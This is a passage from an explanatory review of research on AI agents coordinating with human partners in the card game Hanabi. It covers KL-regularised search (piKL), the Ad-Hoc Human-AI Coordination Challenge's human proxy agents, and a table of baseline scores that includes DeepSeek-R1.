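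Larger projects imitate many people. Imitation alone usually produces a player weaker than the people it copies, so researchers combine it with search or further training, and penalise moves that people would be unlikely to make. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* introduced one such method, piKL. In simplified form, it chooses a policy π to maximise:

- expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

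τ is the policy learned from human games. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more weight on moves that are rare in τ. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single decision, the best compromise gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the expected score after move a.

Suppose the human policy chooses move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but search finds that B is worth half a point more. With λ = 1, the program chooses B about 15% of the time; with λ = 0.1, about 94%. A strongly regularised program (one with a high λ) therefore usually makes the move its partner expects when another is only slightly better, but may choose the other move if it is worth much more.

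With this penalty, SPARTA played Hanabi much better than imitation alone and predicted human moves at least as well. A later version, piKL3, uses the penalty in search, imitation and reinforcement learning. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports two large experiments with live players, in which piKL3 did better than an agent trained simply to play with an imitation of people. Human experts in the experiments did surprisingly poorly in their first games with a varied group of players, so people who are strong with familiar partners can also have trouble with strangers. The method's main limitation is that it needs many human games.

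### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Tests with live players are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues built human proxy agents, programs trained on records of human games to stand in for human partners. The training data came from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games played on hanab.live by people using the H-Group's conventions.

They made the proxies in two steps. First, they used behavioural cloning, which meant training a network to predict the human player's next move from everything that player had seen and done so far. The clones were fragile because a mistake could lead to a position unlike any in the human games. In three-player games with copies of themselves, the clones scored zero about 70% of the time.

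The second step was reinforcement learning in self-play, with a penalty for diverging from the clone. This produced two two-player proxies, which averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points in self-play, and two three-player proxies, which averaged 20.88 and 21.21. Fewer than 1% of their games scored zero.

A separate experiment varied the penalty and showed why the second step needs it. The starting clone averaged 19.53 points in self-play and predicted 67% of human moves in games it hadn't trained on. With a moderate penalty, further training raised the self-play score to 23.42, and the agent still predicted 61% of the moves. Without a penalty, the self-play score rose well above the clone's, but the agent predicted only 33% of the moves and cooperated poorly with the clone. So an agent that starts with human conventions can lose them if it trains only for a high self-play score.

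The researchers released 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, but kept the proxies private so that nobody could train with them. Challenge entrants register their experiments in advance and get one evaluation of 1,000 games for each team size.

The paper also tests several existing methods as baselines. Independent PPO (a self-play method), off-belief learning, other-play and fictitious co-play use no human data. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with 36 self-play agents, each saved at four stages of training. The other learned baselines use the released games. "Best response to a clone" trains an agent to partner a behavioural clone, and "penalised self-play" trains an agent the same way as the proxies, but with much less data.

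Dizdarević and colleagues don't give self-play scores for these baselines. The first column of figures uses the two-player scores that other researchers reported for three of the methods.

| Method | Self-play, 2 players | With proxies, 2 players | With proxies, 3 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | – | 19.41 | 11.89 |
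| Fictitious co-play | – | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Penalised self-play | – | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Independent PPO | 24.19 | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | – | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Behavioural clone | – | 2.12 | 3.31 |

The three methods with known self-play scores rank in the opposite order when they play with the proxies. Their self-play scores are within 0.1 points of each other, but their scores with the proxies are almost 11 points apart. The comparison is exact only for off-belief learning, because the challenge used the published agent. The researchers retrained the other two with different networks, so the retrained agents' self-play scores may have been lower than those in the table.

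More human data helped a great deal. When the clone learned from the full collection instead of the released games, the agent trained to partner it averaged 22.59 points with two players and 18.80 with three. The two-player score nearly matches the proxies' own average of 22.76, but that clone and the proxies learned from the same games, so this test is easier than playing with new people. With only the released games, no method beat off-belief learning, which uses no human data, in two-player games.

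An optional second part of the challenge asks agents to predict people's moves in unseen games. The behavioural clone was the best predictor among the baselines but scored lowest with the proxies. The best response to a clone was one of the worst predictors but had the second-highest score with the proxies in two-player games. An agent can therefore be a good partner for human-like players without playing like them.

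### How far a proxy stands for a person

Dizdarević and colleagues compared their proxies' moves with those people made in human games. In two-player games, a proxy's favourite move matched the person's 63% of the time, and one of its top two matched 82% of the time. With three players, the favourite matched only 43% to 44% of the time. These figures may understate the resemblance, because several moves are often reasonable and people would also choose differently from one another.

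The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did and knew roughly as much about the cards they played. But two groups could match on both measures and still disagree about which card a hint refers to. For more direct evidence, the researchers annotated each move of a game between proxies and judged that 88% of the moves followed the H-Group's conventions. In this game, one player passed up the same playable card three times after its partner had hinted at it.

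Even an accurate proxy would represent only players who use those conventions. The two-player games in the proxies' data average 23.09 points, while Kantack reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on the same site. Part of the difference may come from which games each source counts. The lowest score in the proxies' data is 1, so the data apparently leaves out games that would score zero under the challenge's rules. Unfinished games also matter, since Fukushima and colleagues had to drop 420 of 1,475 usable records of recent games from the site because the games had not ended.

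Off-belief learning averaged 21.04 points with the proxies but only about 12.5 with the people in the Johns Hopkins contest. Kantack doesn't say which level of the agent played in the contest, so the two tests may have used different versions. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that scores with the proxies predict scores with people in general.

People can also change how they play as they get to know a partner. A proxy uses its partner's earlier moves in the same game, but it doesn't learn from one game to the next. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check would be to have people play with the proxies and compare those games with games between people.

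### Language models as partners

Language models may have an advantage over agents that learn only from their own games, because people can explain conventions to them in words. Dizdarević and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a model released in early 2025, without training it on Hanabi. Given only the rules and the current position, it averaged 5.43 points in two-player games. When they added the H-Group's basic conventions, the average rose to 9.91.

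Even with the conventions, the model scored zero in at least half of its two-player games. The games it didn't lose must therefore have averaged at least 19.8 points, so its low average comes mainly from games that ended on the third mistake. One cause may be the instructions, since the rules text printed in the paper swaps two numbers, giving the team three hint tokens and eight lives, although it later says that three mistakes end the game.

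DeepSeek-R1 had the highest three-player averages in the table, but this lead is weak evidence. The model was at most 0.6 points ahead of the next baseline, and it played 100 games per setting while the other methods played 1,000. In some three-player games, the tested agent also fills two of the seats, so the score partly depends on how well it plays with itself.

Other work on language models doesn't test them with human or human-like partners. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) trained a model on expert games to play a text version of Hanabi, then used it to help a Q-learning agent learn faster. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* compares 17 models, far more than the challenge's one, but its scores come from models playing together.
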